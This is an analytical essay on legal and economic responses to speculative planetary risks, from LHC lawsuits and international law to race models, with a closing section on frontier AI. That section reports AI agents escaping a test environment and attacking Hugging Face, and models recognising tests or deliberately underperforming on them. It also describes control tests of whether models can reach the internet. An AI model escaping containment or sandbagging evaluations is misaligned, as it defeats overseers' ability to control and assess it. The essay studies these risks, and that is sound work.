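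- The Administrative Procedure Act lets courts check how agencies make rules and decide cases. Switching on a collider is neither. Some general clauses might cover it, but judges are reluctant to use them without a clearer invitation from Congress.
- The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires an agency to study the environmental effects of a major project. Once the agency has done so properly, it can go ahead even if the findings are bad.

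Johnson thinks this gap is an accident, because Congress passed the first two laws in 1946, before government agencies ran large and exotic experiments. The question of atmospheric ignition was already public by then, contrary to what he says, because Bethe had discussed it in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in March 1946. Still, Congress was surely not thinking of it when it wrote rules on compensation and procedure.

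His remedy is to let private citizens sue an agency whose experiment might plausibly cause an irreversible catastrophe, and to have judges decide without deferring to the agency's own view of the risk. He would apply this not only to colliders but also to NASA's use of plutonium to power spacecraft, which critics said could cause huge numbers of cancers if a spacecraft broke up in the atmosphere.

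### The Hawaii case

Wagner and Luis Sancho, both living in Hawaii, sued over the LHC in March 2008. They named the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American particle-physics laboratory Fermilab, and CERN. Although the machine was in Europe, they argued that the American agencies owed the public an environmental study under NEPA because the agencies had helped build it.

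NEPA covers only "major Federal actions", so *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) depended on how much the United States had paid towards the collider and how much control it had over it. Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii found that the agencies had contributed $531 million towards the $5.84 billion construction cost, about 9%. Earlier courts had held that 10% was too little. The United States had also helped with 38 of the roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets, but it had no vote on CERN's Council. Gillmor concluded that the collider was not a major federal action and that she had no jurisdiction.

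A country's share of the cost is a strange test for whether a planetary risk needs review. If the same $531 million had paid for all of a smaller machine, NEPA would have applied, however safe that machine was. But Congress wrote the law to make American agencies examine their own projects, and Gillmor had to apply it as written.

The judge dismissed the lawsuit over the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) on 26 September 2008, 16 days after beams first circulated in it. The government had submitted CERN's safety report, and three physicists, including Frank Wilczek, had submitted a brief. She considered the brief but did not rule on whether the collider was safe. She also did not rule on the government's arguments that the plaintiffs had no standing, had sued too late and were asking for an order that would achieve nothing.

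Judge Gillmor wrote that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but that the National Environmental Policy Act did not give federal courts jurisdiction over it. She said objectors should use the political process. That advice suits an American laboratory better than CERN, since American voters had no representative who could vote on the LHC.

Winning would not have achieved much either. Johnson points out in his 2009 article that a breach of NEPA would only have required a pause while officials wrote the environmental study. CERN controlled the machine and the American components were already in Geneva, so it's hard to see how pausing the American contribution would have stopped the collider.

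The appeal failed in August 2010, on different grounds. Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reproduces the judgment, in which three judges held that Wagner had no standing, meaning no personal stake that a court could protect. He had to show a "credible threat of harm", and the judges thought he had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences". Any threat would also have come from CERN, not the American government. Nobody had properly served CERN with the papers, so it was not a party to the case, and a ruling for Wagner would not have changed anything at the LHC.

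This was as close as an American court came to assessing the danger. The judges ruled on what Wagner had alleged and did not decide whether Giddings and Mangano's argument about white dwarfs proved him wrong. A plaintiff in his position must show a credible threat before a court will consider the science, but it is hard to show one without arguing the science.

### CERN's immunity

Objectors could not simply sue CERN in its host countries, Switzerland and France, because its agreements with them protect it from their courts. Officials also may not enter its grounds or seize its documents without its consent. A later protocol gives it immunity throughout its member states for its official activities. When a German woman living in Zurich sued CERN in Switzerland in June 2008, the court dismissed the case because of CERN's immunity.

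States give international organisations this protection so that no single member can control them through its own courts. In return, CERN must offer private people a way to settle disputes with it, such as arbitration. Johnson knew of no objector who had asked for this, and doubted it would help, since CERN would largely decide the form of the proceedings.

Johnson saw a better chance in Illinois. CERN had no immunity in American courts, and it relied on Fermilab, near Chicago, to process about an eighth of the LHC's data. Johnson thought this connection was more than enough for an Illinois court to hear a case against CERN, but nobody tested the argument. A post on the blog Conflict of Laws expressed disappointment that Gillmor could dismiss the Hawaii case on purely domestic grounds, without having to consider how far an American court's power reached. Even with jurisdiction, an Illinois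 judge would have struggled to enforce an order against a collider under France and Switzerland.

Another group of objectors, including Otto Rössler, went to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. On 29 August 2008, the court refused their request for an emergency order to delay the LHC's start. According to Johnson, it did so in a short email that gave no reasons. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the court rejected the complaint, but also that it had yet to decide whether the LHC violated the right to life. No ruling on the safety evidence is known to have followed.

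### The German Constitutional Court on speculative danger

The woman who had sued in Zurich also tried the German courts. She asked them to make Germany use its influence as a CERN member state to keep the LHC at energies that older accelerators had already reached. She did not ask them to give orders to CERN itself. The administrative courts refused, and in February 2010 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court declined to hear her complaint (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

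The German court gave fuller reasons than any other. The German constitution protects the right to life, and the judges accepted that this can oblige the state to act against a danger known only from theory. The greater the possible harm, the lower the probability that triggers this duty. For harm on an "apocalyptic" scale, the current state of science and technology must "practically exclude" the event. If experts cannot exclude it, the state must take precautions and stop any participation of its own in the activity.

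This standard appears strict, though the judges gave no number, and they then limited it in two ways. First, some uncertainty remains even when there is no reasonable scientific doubt, and everyone in a technological society has to live with it. Second, the government, not the courts, must gather the evidence and weigh conflicting scientific opinions. A judge checks whether it has done so responsibly but cannot settle the scientific dispute.

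The complaint failed because it did not give a coherent account of the danger. The woman relied partly on ideas, such as an "atto-quasar", that she said nobody had published or worked out in theory. She also argued that the state had to disprove the warning by experiment. The Bundesverfassungsgericht held that a person who raises an alarm must first give reasons for it and address the counter-arguments, however large the feared disaster. Otherwise anyone could stop any research by inventing a catastrophe. The judges contrasted her case with earlier ones about nuclear power, in which everyone agreed that the radioactivity existed and could kill.

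Asking for a coherent account is reasonable, but few citizens could give one of black holes in extra dimensions. Plaga had published his reasoning and answered his critics, so he would have had a stronger case than this complainant. He might still have lost, because the government could have relied on the majority view among physicists. The judges did not decide whether Germany has any duty to protect people from an international organisation it belongs to.

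The judges found that the government had assessed the risk properly, but news coverage made the decision look like a broader finding that the LHC was safe. *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010) quotes the court as adding that "overwhelming scientific opinion" saw no danger. The corresponding sentence in the decision is in the summary of the background, and the German word translated as "overwhelming" means "predominant".

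A later German case came closest to a ruling on the evidence. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes a machine translation of an official statement that, given CERN's reports of 2003 and 2008, a hazard was "impossible" according to the state of science. The court apparently accepted the safety case, but it relied on CERN's own reports, and nothing suggests that it called independent physicists to test them.

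### Why the usual test for an injunction breaks down

An objector who found a court with power over CERN would have needed an injunction, an order to stop, because compensation would be useless. Johnson explains that American courts rarely forbid an activity just because it is risky. They normally deal with injuries that have already happened and leave general safety to regulators, but no regulator was responsible for colliders.

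One exception is a 1946 case about a coal mine in Kentucky that was removing the pillars of coal that held up a mountainside above a railway. The trial judge refused to intervene because a landslide was unlikely to hit a passing train. A federal appeals court reversed him, saying that a court "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds". This reasoning fits the LHC less well than Johnson suggests, because the trial judge had found that the ground would probably slip, and nobody doubted that landslides can kill. Taken literally, the court's standard would also forbid any activity with some chance of killing someone, including running trains.

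A judge asked for a preliminary injunction, which stops an activity until the trial, compares the harm of wrongly refusing the order with the harm of wrongly granting it. Richard Posner, who later applied cost-benefit analysis to RHIC, put this into a formula in a 1986 case. Simplified for a collider, the judge should grant the order if

p × L > (1 − p) × D

where p is the probability that the machine would destroy the Earth, L is the loss if it did, and D is the cost of delaying a safe machine. With Posner's $600 trillion for L and, say, $1 billion for D, the judge should stop the machine if p is above about 1.7 in a million. If L is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. The objector then wins with any story that isn't strictly impossible. So does someone who claims, on equally thin evidence, that stopping the machine would prevent a discovery on which humanity's survival depends.

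Some American courts also grant an injunction if the balance of harm tips "sharply" towards the plaintiff and the case raises "serious questions". A risk of destroying the world would tip the balance that far, so the ruling would depend on whether the questions are serious. Johnson notes that a judge might have ten days' notice before deciding this, and would have to assess a calculation that CERN's John Ellis thought even well-educated physicists might not follow.

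Expert witnesses would not solve the problem, since nearly all of them would be physicists who wanted the results or critics who feared for their lives. American judges are supposed to screen out unreliable experts, partly by asking whether anyone can test their theories, but the only direct test of whether the LHC would destroy the Earth was to run it.

In November 2008 the US Supreme Court made such injunctions harder to get. It held in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, a case about naval sonar and whales, that a plaintiff must show that irreparable harm is likely, not merely possible. This test spares judges the infinite-loss problem by excluding unlikely catastrophes, however large, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone would apparently fail it.

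### Johnson's alternative

Johnson proposes that judges examine the people and methods behind a safety assurance instead of trying to settle the physics. They would ask whether the underlying theory is likely to change, whether the scientific work could contain mistakes, whether the organisation has been credulous or neglectful, and whether bias or outside influence could have affected the result.

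Judges routinely deal with matters such as a reviewer working for the laboratory under review, or physicists reversing their view within about two years on whether colliders could make black holes. They can see these things without being able to check how fast a black hole would grow in extra dimensions.

The main objection is that a machine can be safe even if its safety review was poor. Johnson's questions help to estimate the chance that the safety argument is wrong, but give almost no information about the chance of disaster if it is wrong. A court could therefore halt a safe experiment because its defenders were careless or had a conflict of interest, and almost any particle-physics laboratory would do badly on the question of bias.

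A milder court order would meet much of this objection. If a court found the safety review unreliable, it could require outsiders to conduct a new one before the machine reached full power. For the LHC, that might have added some months to a project that had already taken more than a decade. The court would still have to decide when a warning was plausible enough to justify even a new review, which was the difficulty the German judges faced.

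### What one state owes another

Governments have legal options that private objectors lack. The basic rule on cross-border harm comes from a dispute over a metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphurous fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. Canada and the United States agreed to arbitration, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may let its territory be used to cause serious injury by fumes in another, if there is "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. It ordered Canada to pay for past damage and limited the smelter's future emissions.

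The *Trail Smelter* award was already four years old at the time of the Trinity test. It would not have been much help to a government that had somehow learned of the danger, because the tribunal dealt with visible damage, not a small chance of disaster.

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, issued articles on preventing cross-border harm from hazardous activities. They cover activities with a high probability of causing significant harm and those with "a low probability of causing disastrous" harm. The Commission reasoned that risk combines how likely an accident is with how bad it would be. It set no minimum probability, but its commentary limits the duty to prevent harm to risks that a properly informed observer would have recognised.

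If an activity qualifies, the articles set out a sequence of duties. The state where it takes place must:

1. assess the possible harm before authorising it;
2. notify the states likely to suffer and send them the information behind the assessment;
3. wait up to six months for their reply before deciding;
4. consult them, if they ask, about how to prevent or reduce the risk.

If the states cannot agree, the one planning the activity may still go ahead, but it must take the others' interests into account. Under the articles, then, threatened states can object to the activity but cannot block it. A state may also withhold information vital to its national security, although it must share as much as it can. A state running a modern Manhattan Project would use that exception. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat some of the duties in them as binding customary law.

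The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, confirmed one of those duties in its *Pulp Mills* judgment of April 2010. Argentina had complained about two paper-pulp mills that Uruguay authorised on the river between the two countries. The Court held that general international law requires an environmental impact assessment where a planned industrial activity may cause significant cross-border harm. It also found that Uruguay had broken a treaty by authorising the mills before properly informing Argentina, but the only remedy it gave Argentina was a declaration of that breach. The Court let the one mill that was built keep operating because Argentina had not proved that it was polluting the river unlawfully.

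In a 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the ICJ said that a state must first consider for itself whether its project carries a risk of significant harm. If it does, the state must carry out a full assessment, and it has to notify and consult its neighbours only if that assessment confirms the risk. For a planetary risk, the home government's own experts would therefore determine whether other countries had to be consulted. France and Switzerland could have said that they had no duty to notify anyone because CERN's reviews had found no danger.

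The International Court of Justice could have heard a foreign government's objection only if both states had consented to its jurisdiction. Some states, including Switzerland, have accepted that jurisdiction in advance for many disputes, but France withdrew its general acceptance in 1974 and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s. Only states can be parties to the court's cases, so nobody could have sued CERN there.

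### Australia and New Zealand against France

The closest precedent for states contesting a risk that another state imposed on them is the Nuclear Tests cases against France. From 1966 France tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over French Polynesia, and the wind carried radioactive fallout across the South Pacific. In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to declare the tests unlawful. The doses were small, and France maintained that they were harmless. Australia argued that France had no right to deposit any fallout on its territory without its consent, or to expose its people to a risk that brought them no benefit. France later withdrew its acceptance of the court's compulsory jurisdiction because of the cases.

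In June 1973 the International Court of Justice voted 8 to 6 for an interim order that France should avoid tests that caused fallout on Australia or New Zealand. France denied that the Court had jurisdiction, did not appear, and carried out two more series of atmospheric tests. In 1974 it announced that it would test underground from 1975. That December the Court ruled, by 9 votes to 6, that France's public statements were legally binding and left nothing to decide, so it did not rule on whether the tests had been lawful.

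Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, since France never tested in the atmosphere again. It is uncertain how much credit the Court deserves, because France also faced protests, boycotts and diplomatic pressure, and it could test underground instead. When France announced new underground tests in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen the case. The Court refused because its 1974 judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests. France exploded six devices in the new series.

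The case is encouraging because two fairly small powers took a nuclear state to court and ended with a binding promise. But the interim order did not stop any tests, and France kept exploding bombs for the roughly two years it took to change course. The delay added to the harm from fallout, which built up gradually, but a test that ignited the atmosphere would have done all its harm before the court could act again. Australia could also measure the fallout, so the parties argued about how much it mattered rather than whether it existed.

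### The climate opinions of 2025

In a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, the ICJ said that states' customary duty to prevent significant environmental harm applies to the global climate as well as to harm between neighbouring states. States must take greater care as the probability and severity of the harm increase, and a lack of full scientific certainty does not excuse them from acting. The Court added that states owe this duty to the whole international community, so any state, even one that has suffered no special injury, can demand that another comply.

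The Inter-American Court of Human Rights went further in an opinion released the same month. A majority of its judges placed the ban on irreversible damage to the planet's vital ecosystems among the few rules that no treaty can override. Neither opinion is binding in the way a judgment between two parties is, and the United States does not accept the Inter-American Court's jurisdiction.

The ICJ's opinion makes it harder to argue that a risk spread across the whole world falls outside the duty to prevent harm. Every state's right to complain matters less here, because a planetary risk threatens each state's own territory. The opinion does not give the ICJ jurisdiction over a state that refuses to accept it. The judges also did not decide what a government must do about a danger that most relevant experts reject, since they relied on a broad scientific consensus that greenhouse gases cause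 serious harm.

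## Why one nation accepts more risk than the world as a whole would

A government acting only out of self-interest need not consider other countries, though international law may require it to. A simple model shows how much this changes the risk a government would accept.

Suppose an experiment has a probability p of killing everyone. If it goes well, nation i gains a benefit Bᵢ. If it goes badly, the nation suffers a loss Lᵢ, which includes the deaths of its own citizens but nobody else's. By Posner's cost-benefit test, applied to this nation alone, it should go ahead if p is below

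Bᵢ ÷ Lᵢ

This is the national threshold, the highest probability of catastrophe that a nation would accept if it counted only its own gains and losses. The global threshold is B ÷ L, where B and L are the totals for everyone. Dividing one by the other gives

national threshold ÷ global threshold = (Bᵢ ÷ B) ÷ (Lᵢ ÷ L)

which is the nation's share of the benefit divided by its share of the loss.

In an invented example, the world gains 100 units if a project succeeds and loses 1,000,000 in a catastrophe, so the project is worth the risk to the world only if the chance of catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000. A nation with half the benefit and 5% of the loss would gain 50 and lose 50,000, so its threshold is 1 in 1,000, ten times higher. If the risk lies between these two thresholds, the nation goes ahead although the world as a whole expects to lose. A nation with 5% of the loss but only 1% of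 the benefit has a threshold of 1 in 50,000, so it would object even to some risks that are worth taking for the world.

The gap is wider for weapons, because part of a weapon's value to its owner is the harm it can do to others. If one nation gains 50 units and the rest of the world loses 40, the total benefit is 10. If that nation would bear 5% of the loss from a global catastrophe, the highest risk it would accept is 100 times the highest risk acceptable for the world as a whole. If the others lose more than the nation gains, no risk is acceptable for the world as a whole.

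### What a rival changes

Suppose now that if the nation holds back, a rival will take the same gamble with probability q. Holding back then leaves some of the danger in place, and if the rival wins, the nation suffers a further loss Rᵢ. For small p, the average results are

- going ahead: Bᵢ − pLᵢ
- holding back: −q(Rᵢ + pLᵢ)

The nation does better by going ahead if p is below

(Bᵢ + qRᵢ) ÷ ((1 − q)Lᵢ)

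Suppose B = 1, R = 1 and L = 1,000. Without a rival, the threshold is 0.1%. If q is 0.5, it is 1.5 ÷ 500, or 0.3%. The fear of losing raises the numerator from 1 to 1.5, and the denominator falls from 1,000 to 500 because half of the danger would exist whatever the nation did. The threshold rises to about 1.9% at q = 0.9 and about 17% at q = 0.99, although the catastrophe would be just as bad.

The formula assumes that a second attempt would add no danger. This is reasonable for atmospheric ignition, since a German bomb of the same size would have been about as likely to ignite the air as an American one. It is less reasonable for a technology where every attempt carries its own risk of an accident, because the nation may then add its own risk to the rival's instead of replacing it. Governments also influence each other's q, because a nation that prepares to go ahead out of fear of a rival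 gives that rival a reason to do the same.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes an extreme case of this argument, in which two nations race to deploy an AI that can do all human intellectual work, and each assumes that the other will deploy if it does not. A catastrophe would harm both nations equally, whoever caused it, so the harm cancels out when a nation compares leading with following. The severity of the catastrophe therefore does not affect when they deploy. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, in which a country that holds its fire can expect to survive.

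For example, suppose building the AI costs 1 unit, it has a 90% chance of being safe, a catastrophe causes each nation a loss of 100, and the winner takes the whole prize. By Tan's formulas, a racing nation deploys once the prize is worth about 1.1. A nation without a rival would wait until it was worth 12, and a planner who cared about both nations would wait until it was worth 23. The planner's threshold is about twice that of the nation without a rival, as the share formula predicts, because that nation would receive all of the benefit and bear half of the loss.

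A nation may also think that it is more careful than its rival. Suppose it puts its own risk at 1% and the rival's at 3%, and sees a 50% chance that the rival will go ahead if it doesn't. Going ahead then reduces the total risk from 1.5% to 1%. On these estimates, it should go ahead even if it gains nothing else, and the worse the catastrophe, the stronger its reason. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium", and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that some people already treat the danger of misaligned AI as an argument for racing. But both rivals can believe they are the more careful one.

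Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) reach a much more hopeful conclusion from another model of two states in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. In their model, racing to build a superintelligence carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none. Their formulas give two cut-offs when the states are equally capable, the winner takes everything and technological uncertainty is fairly low. Each state will keep to a mutual pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Above 8.9 times, it will pause even if the other state races. Most people would surely put human extinction far above both ratios.

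The two models differ on whether holding back makes anyone safer. Tan assumes that it does not, because the rival will deploy anyway. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that has paused still wins safely about 18% of the time against an equal rival that is racing. This overstates the benefit of pausing, since a country that has really stopped work can hardly win. Without this chance of winning, a state would never gain by pausing alone in their model either. A mutual pause could still benefit both states, because breaking it would create a danger that did not exist before.

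### The unilateralist's curse

Even nations that cared equally about everyone could take too much risk, because when any of them can act alone, the one with the most optimistic estimate determines whether the action happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine 20 countries that can each cool the planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide that the harm would outweigh the good, but the other disagrees and goes ahead, affecting everyone.

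In their model, each actor's estimate is the true value of the project plus a random error. Let the true value be −1, so that the project does harm, and let the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An actor wrongly judges the project worthwhile if its error is above +1, which happens about 16% of the time. With N independent actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

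1 − 0.84ᴺ

| Actors able to proceed alone | Chance that someone does |
|---|---|
| 1 | 16% |
| 4 | 50% |
| 5 | 58% |
| 10 | 82% |
| 20 | 97% |

Real governments read the same research and consult some of the same experts, so their errors are not independent and the effect is weaker than in the table. But shared errors could also make all of them too optimistic at once.

Bostrom and colleagues propose several remedies. The actors can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. If they can't communicate, each can ask what the project is worth if its own estimate is the highest. In a version of the model where projects are as likely to be good as bad, two actors should each require an estimated value of at least 0.54 before proceeding, and four should require about 1. The actors can also leave the decision to the group, through a law, an institution or a majority vote. In 1974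 American microbiologists agreed to stop experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they had discussed the dangers. The moratorium held until the next year, when a conference at Asilomar, California, agreed on guidelines.

National law leaves the problem between nations unsolved, because the country that views a project most favourably is the most likely to permit it. If nations vote but only those able to run the experiment take part, the voters may be the ones that already thought it worth developing, while most of the people in danger have no say. Requiring unanimous consent would create the opposite bias, since the most pessimistic nation could block a project that was good for everyone.

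One objection is that dissenters acting alone have often done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may favour them, citing Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, builds on this concession. The objection is fair for leaks and inventions, where a few great successes can make up for many failures, but it is much weaker for planetary risks because no later success could make up for a single failure.

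### What growth is worth

The benefits and losses in the examples so far were invented. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to work out how people should weigh the prosperity that AI might bring against their survival. He supposes that each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, though he says the 1% is made up.

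American agencies value a life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years. That is about six times the average person's annual consumption of $40,000. One year of AI therefore costs 1% of six years' consumption, or 6% of one year's, and brings a gain of 10%, so it is worth using. But as people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to what they consume. They should stop using AI when a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, because the cost then equals the gain.

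How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so growth stays attractive for a long time. Jones finds that people should then use the AI for 40 years, by which time they would be 55 times richer and would have accepted a 33% chance of extinction. At γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they would be 57% richer and would have accepted a 4% chance. At γ = 3, the accepted chance falls to 2%. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the expected loss is equivalent to 12% of a year's consumption, which exceeds the 10% gain, so they should never start.

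In a second version of the model, all the risk comes at once, and growth is faster afterward if humanity survives. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Unlimited consumption at once | Growth of 10% a year, and death rates halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, well-being has an upper limit, so even unlimited consumption is worth little more than fast growth. Longer lives are worth much more, because people are accepting a chance of dying now in exchange for a lower chance of dying later.

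These figures are thousands of times higher than the three in a million attributed to Compton. Much of the difference comes from the size of the potential benefit, since no collider could make everyone several times richer. Jones's method also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, and that view would lower the figures. Giving more weight to the future also lowers them, unless AI lengthens lives. They can then rise above 90%, because future generations would live longer too.

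In Jones's model, a single planner decides for everyone and there are no rivals or foreigners, so his results are closer to global thresholds than national ones. But they show why nations might disagree even about a danger they shared equally. At γ = 2, people who consume half as much as the average American value a year of life at only 2.5 times their annual consumption. For them, a 2% annual risk is as bad as losing 5% of a year's consumption, and it brings a gain of 10%, so they would accept a gamble that Americans should refuse.

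### The bomb and the colliders compared

The United States had about 6% of the world's population in 1945. If it had received the whole benefit of the bomb and counted only its own deaths, with each life valued equally, it would have accepted a risk of global catastrophe about 16 times as high as the world as a whole would. The true ratio could be higher, because a weapon threatens other countries, or lower, because many people outside America would gain from an earlier end to the war.

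Fear of a rival was strongest at the start. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that a uranium bomb might be possible and at first decided to tell nobody. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he changed his mind when war broke out because Germany was probably working on a bomb, and he triggered Britain's bomb project by telling his colleagues. That overstates his part, since a 1940 memorandum by Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls did more to start the project. Compton reportedly thought even Nazi rule was better than the end of mankind, but that implies only that R is smaller than L. In the worked example, R is a thousandth of L and still helps to triple the threshold.

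Rotblat later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. By the time of the Trinity test, Germany had been out of the war for ten weeks, so the German threat no longer justified accepting the risk. The war with Japan continued, and the Soviet Union might eventually have taken the same risk, as it did in 1949. But a rival several years behind is a weaker reason to hurry, because there is time to check the danger first. Bethe, for example, published his comparison with the stars within nine months of the test.

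The model explains the incentives in 1945, not how anyone actually decided, since neither president is known to have heard of the danger.

The gap between the national and global risk thresholds should be much smaller for the colliders, because physicists everywhere could use the published results. If CERN's member states, with 7% of the world's population, received a third of the LHC's benefits, including knowledge, contracts, training and prestige, their threshold would be about five times the global one. They also paid most of the bill, which reduces their net benefit and could remove the gap. The LHC did have a competitor in the search for the Higgs boson, Fermilab's Tevatron, but losing that race would have damaged the member states' prestige, not their security. The Tevatron also ran at about a seventh of the LHC's design energy, so operating it did not involve the same risk.

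Tan suggests sharing the prize as a remedy for races in general. In the numerical example above, guaranteeing the loser about 48% of the prize would make a racing nation wait as long as the planner would. Scientists who publish their results already share much of the prize.

The model gives a larger gap for the physicists than for their governments. Suppose that 10,000 physicists received a tenth of the LHC's benefits. They made up less than two millionths of the world's population, so their threshold would be more than 60,000 times the global one. This arithmetic underlies Johnson's reply to the claim that physicists would never endanger their own children.

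### Whether sharing the danger closes the gap

A government that destroys the world also kills its own citizens, so it has a strong selfish reason to be careful. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's annual output per person. If AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, his main calculation justifies spending 15.8% of national income a year to reduce it. The average over ten million simulations with different assumptions is 8.1%, although in a third of them the best amount is zero. None of these figures counts future generations. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would make the US government do far more to prevent catastrophes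 than it does now.

A government that ignored its own citizens' deaths would accept almost any risk. Counting those deaths narrows the gap between the national and global thresholds but doesn't close it, because most of the people at risk are foreigners. Suppose a project is worth $1 trillion, with all the benefit going to the United States. Valuing about 340 million Americans at $10 million each makes the national loss $3.4 quadrillion, which gives a national threshold of 1 in 3,400. Valuing all 8.2 billion people at the same amount gives a global threshold of 1 in 82,000.

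At a risk of 1 in 10,000, the project would cause an expected 34,000 deaths in the United States. The government would value these at $340 billion, which is less than the benefit, so it would go ahead. Worldwide, the expected deaths are 820,000, or $8.2 trillion at the same value per death, which is about eight times the benefit. If there is also a rival with q = 0.5, and the United States would lose $1 trillion if the rival won, the national threshold rises further, to about 1 in 1,100.

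The gap between the national and global thresholds depends on how analysts value foreign lives. If they value lives by what people can afford to pay for their own safety, Americans account for at least a quarter of the world's loss, because they earn about a quarter of its income. The national threshold is then at most four times the global one. The gap is smaller by this method only because it gives less weight to the lives of poorer people.

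The gap would also shrink if governments cared about humanity's whole future. A government that gave full weight to Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives would face almost the same loss as the world as a whole. Shulman and Thornley doubt that a democratic government could base its policy on giving those lives full weight, because most voters have only limited concern for people who may never be born.

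## Whether frontier AI allows a comparable risk calculation

A risk threshold is useful only to someone who can compare it with the actual chance of catastrophe. For AI, Jones made up his 1% and Roussel and colleagues assumed their 15%. By contrast, the physicists who reviewed the bomb and the colliders could apply known physical laws to a specific mechanism and make deliberately pessimistic assumptions. For the colliders, they also had a record of similar collisions in nature.

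### What carries over from the physicists' reviews

Developers of frontier AI can name ways it could cause serious harm. A model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into essential computer systems. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could also escape their control. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* in August 2026 that divides the danger from misalignment into pathways and assesses each separately.

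Part of this mechanism has already occurred. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. Some got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody has seen a strangelet, so in this respect the danger from AI is less speculative than the collider scenarios.

The rest of the mechanism is vaguer. A model that got loose would still have to do something that killed nearly everyone, while people tried to stop it, and nobody has a complete list of the ways it might do so. Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims, including that its "threat modeling is sufficient", which means roughly that it hasn't left out an important route to disaster. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had the same difficulty with their "less simple mode of burning", and the designers of Castle Bravo overlooked an important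 reaction.

AI's closest equivalent to a physical law is the scaling law, which relates a model's performance to its size and the computing power used to train it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the relationship has held across six orders of magnitude of model size, but calls scaling laws "empirical regularities, not mathematical guarantees" that may fail beyond the range already observed. Scaling laws also predict only technical scores, and no known law connects those scores to the chance of a catastrophe. Engineers can write down every arithmetical step a model performs and still be unable to predict what it will do. Strangelets present a similar problem, because the theory determines their properties but nobody can solve the equations.

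A worst-case calculation needs an upper limit. The Los Alamos physicists had one because the size of a nitrogen nucleus limits how fast nitrogen can fuse. AI developers can assume the worst about a model's intentions and test whether their safeguards would contain it if it were hostile. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the live internet or get past security boundaries. But such a test covers only the models that take part, and nobody knows an upper limit for the next model's abilities.

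Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, or deliberately do badly at it, whereas nitrogen nuclei react the same way whether or not anyone is measuring them. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Frontier AI has no natural equivalent of the cosmic-ray evidence. The closest substitute is the short record of earlier models, and Anthropic cites its experience with them as evidence that hidden, severe misalignment is unlikely. By the cautious rule from the bridge example, 50 comparable models without a catastrophe would put an upper bound of 3 ÷ 50, or 6%, on the risk from the next one. Matching Dar and colleagues' bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ would take 150 million such models.

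Successive models are not really comparable either, since each generation is more capable than the last. The AI commentator thezvi argues in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the risk is rising because alignment methods are improving more slowly than capabilities, and that the absence of a big disaster so far only modestly offsets this. That is a matter of judgement, but if the methods are falling behind, AI differs from the colliders, where hotter debris made each new machine less likely than the last to produce a strangelet.

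### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, the physicist who had worked with Bostrom on collider risk, proposed in 2025 that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at everything. He and three colleagues at MIT named this probability the Compton constant. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he told reporters, as quoted in PC Gamer. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a method and published their results, the figures would create political pressure for safeguards.

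Naming the constant after Compton perpetuates the confusion over his number. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the constant, calls the story apocryphal and gives the figure as 3 × 10⁻⁵, ten times what Buck reported. A Guardian article about the proposal, copied on News Sniffer as *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, repeats the mistaken "one in three million". Both treat Compton's limit as a calculated result, and their figures differ by a factor of 90.

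### What Engels and colleagues measured

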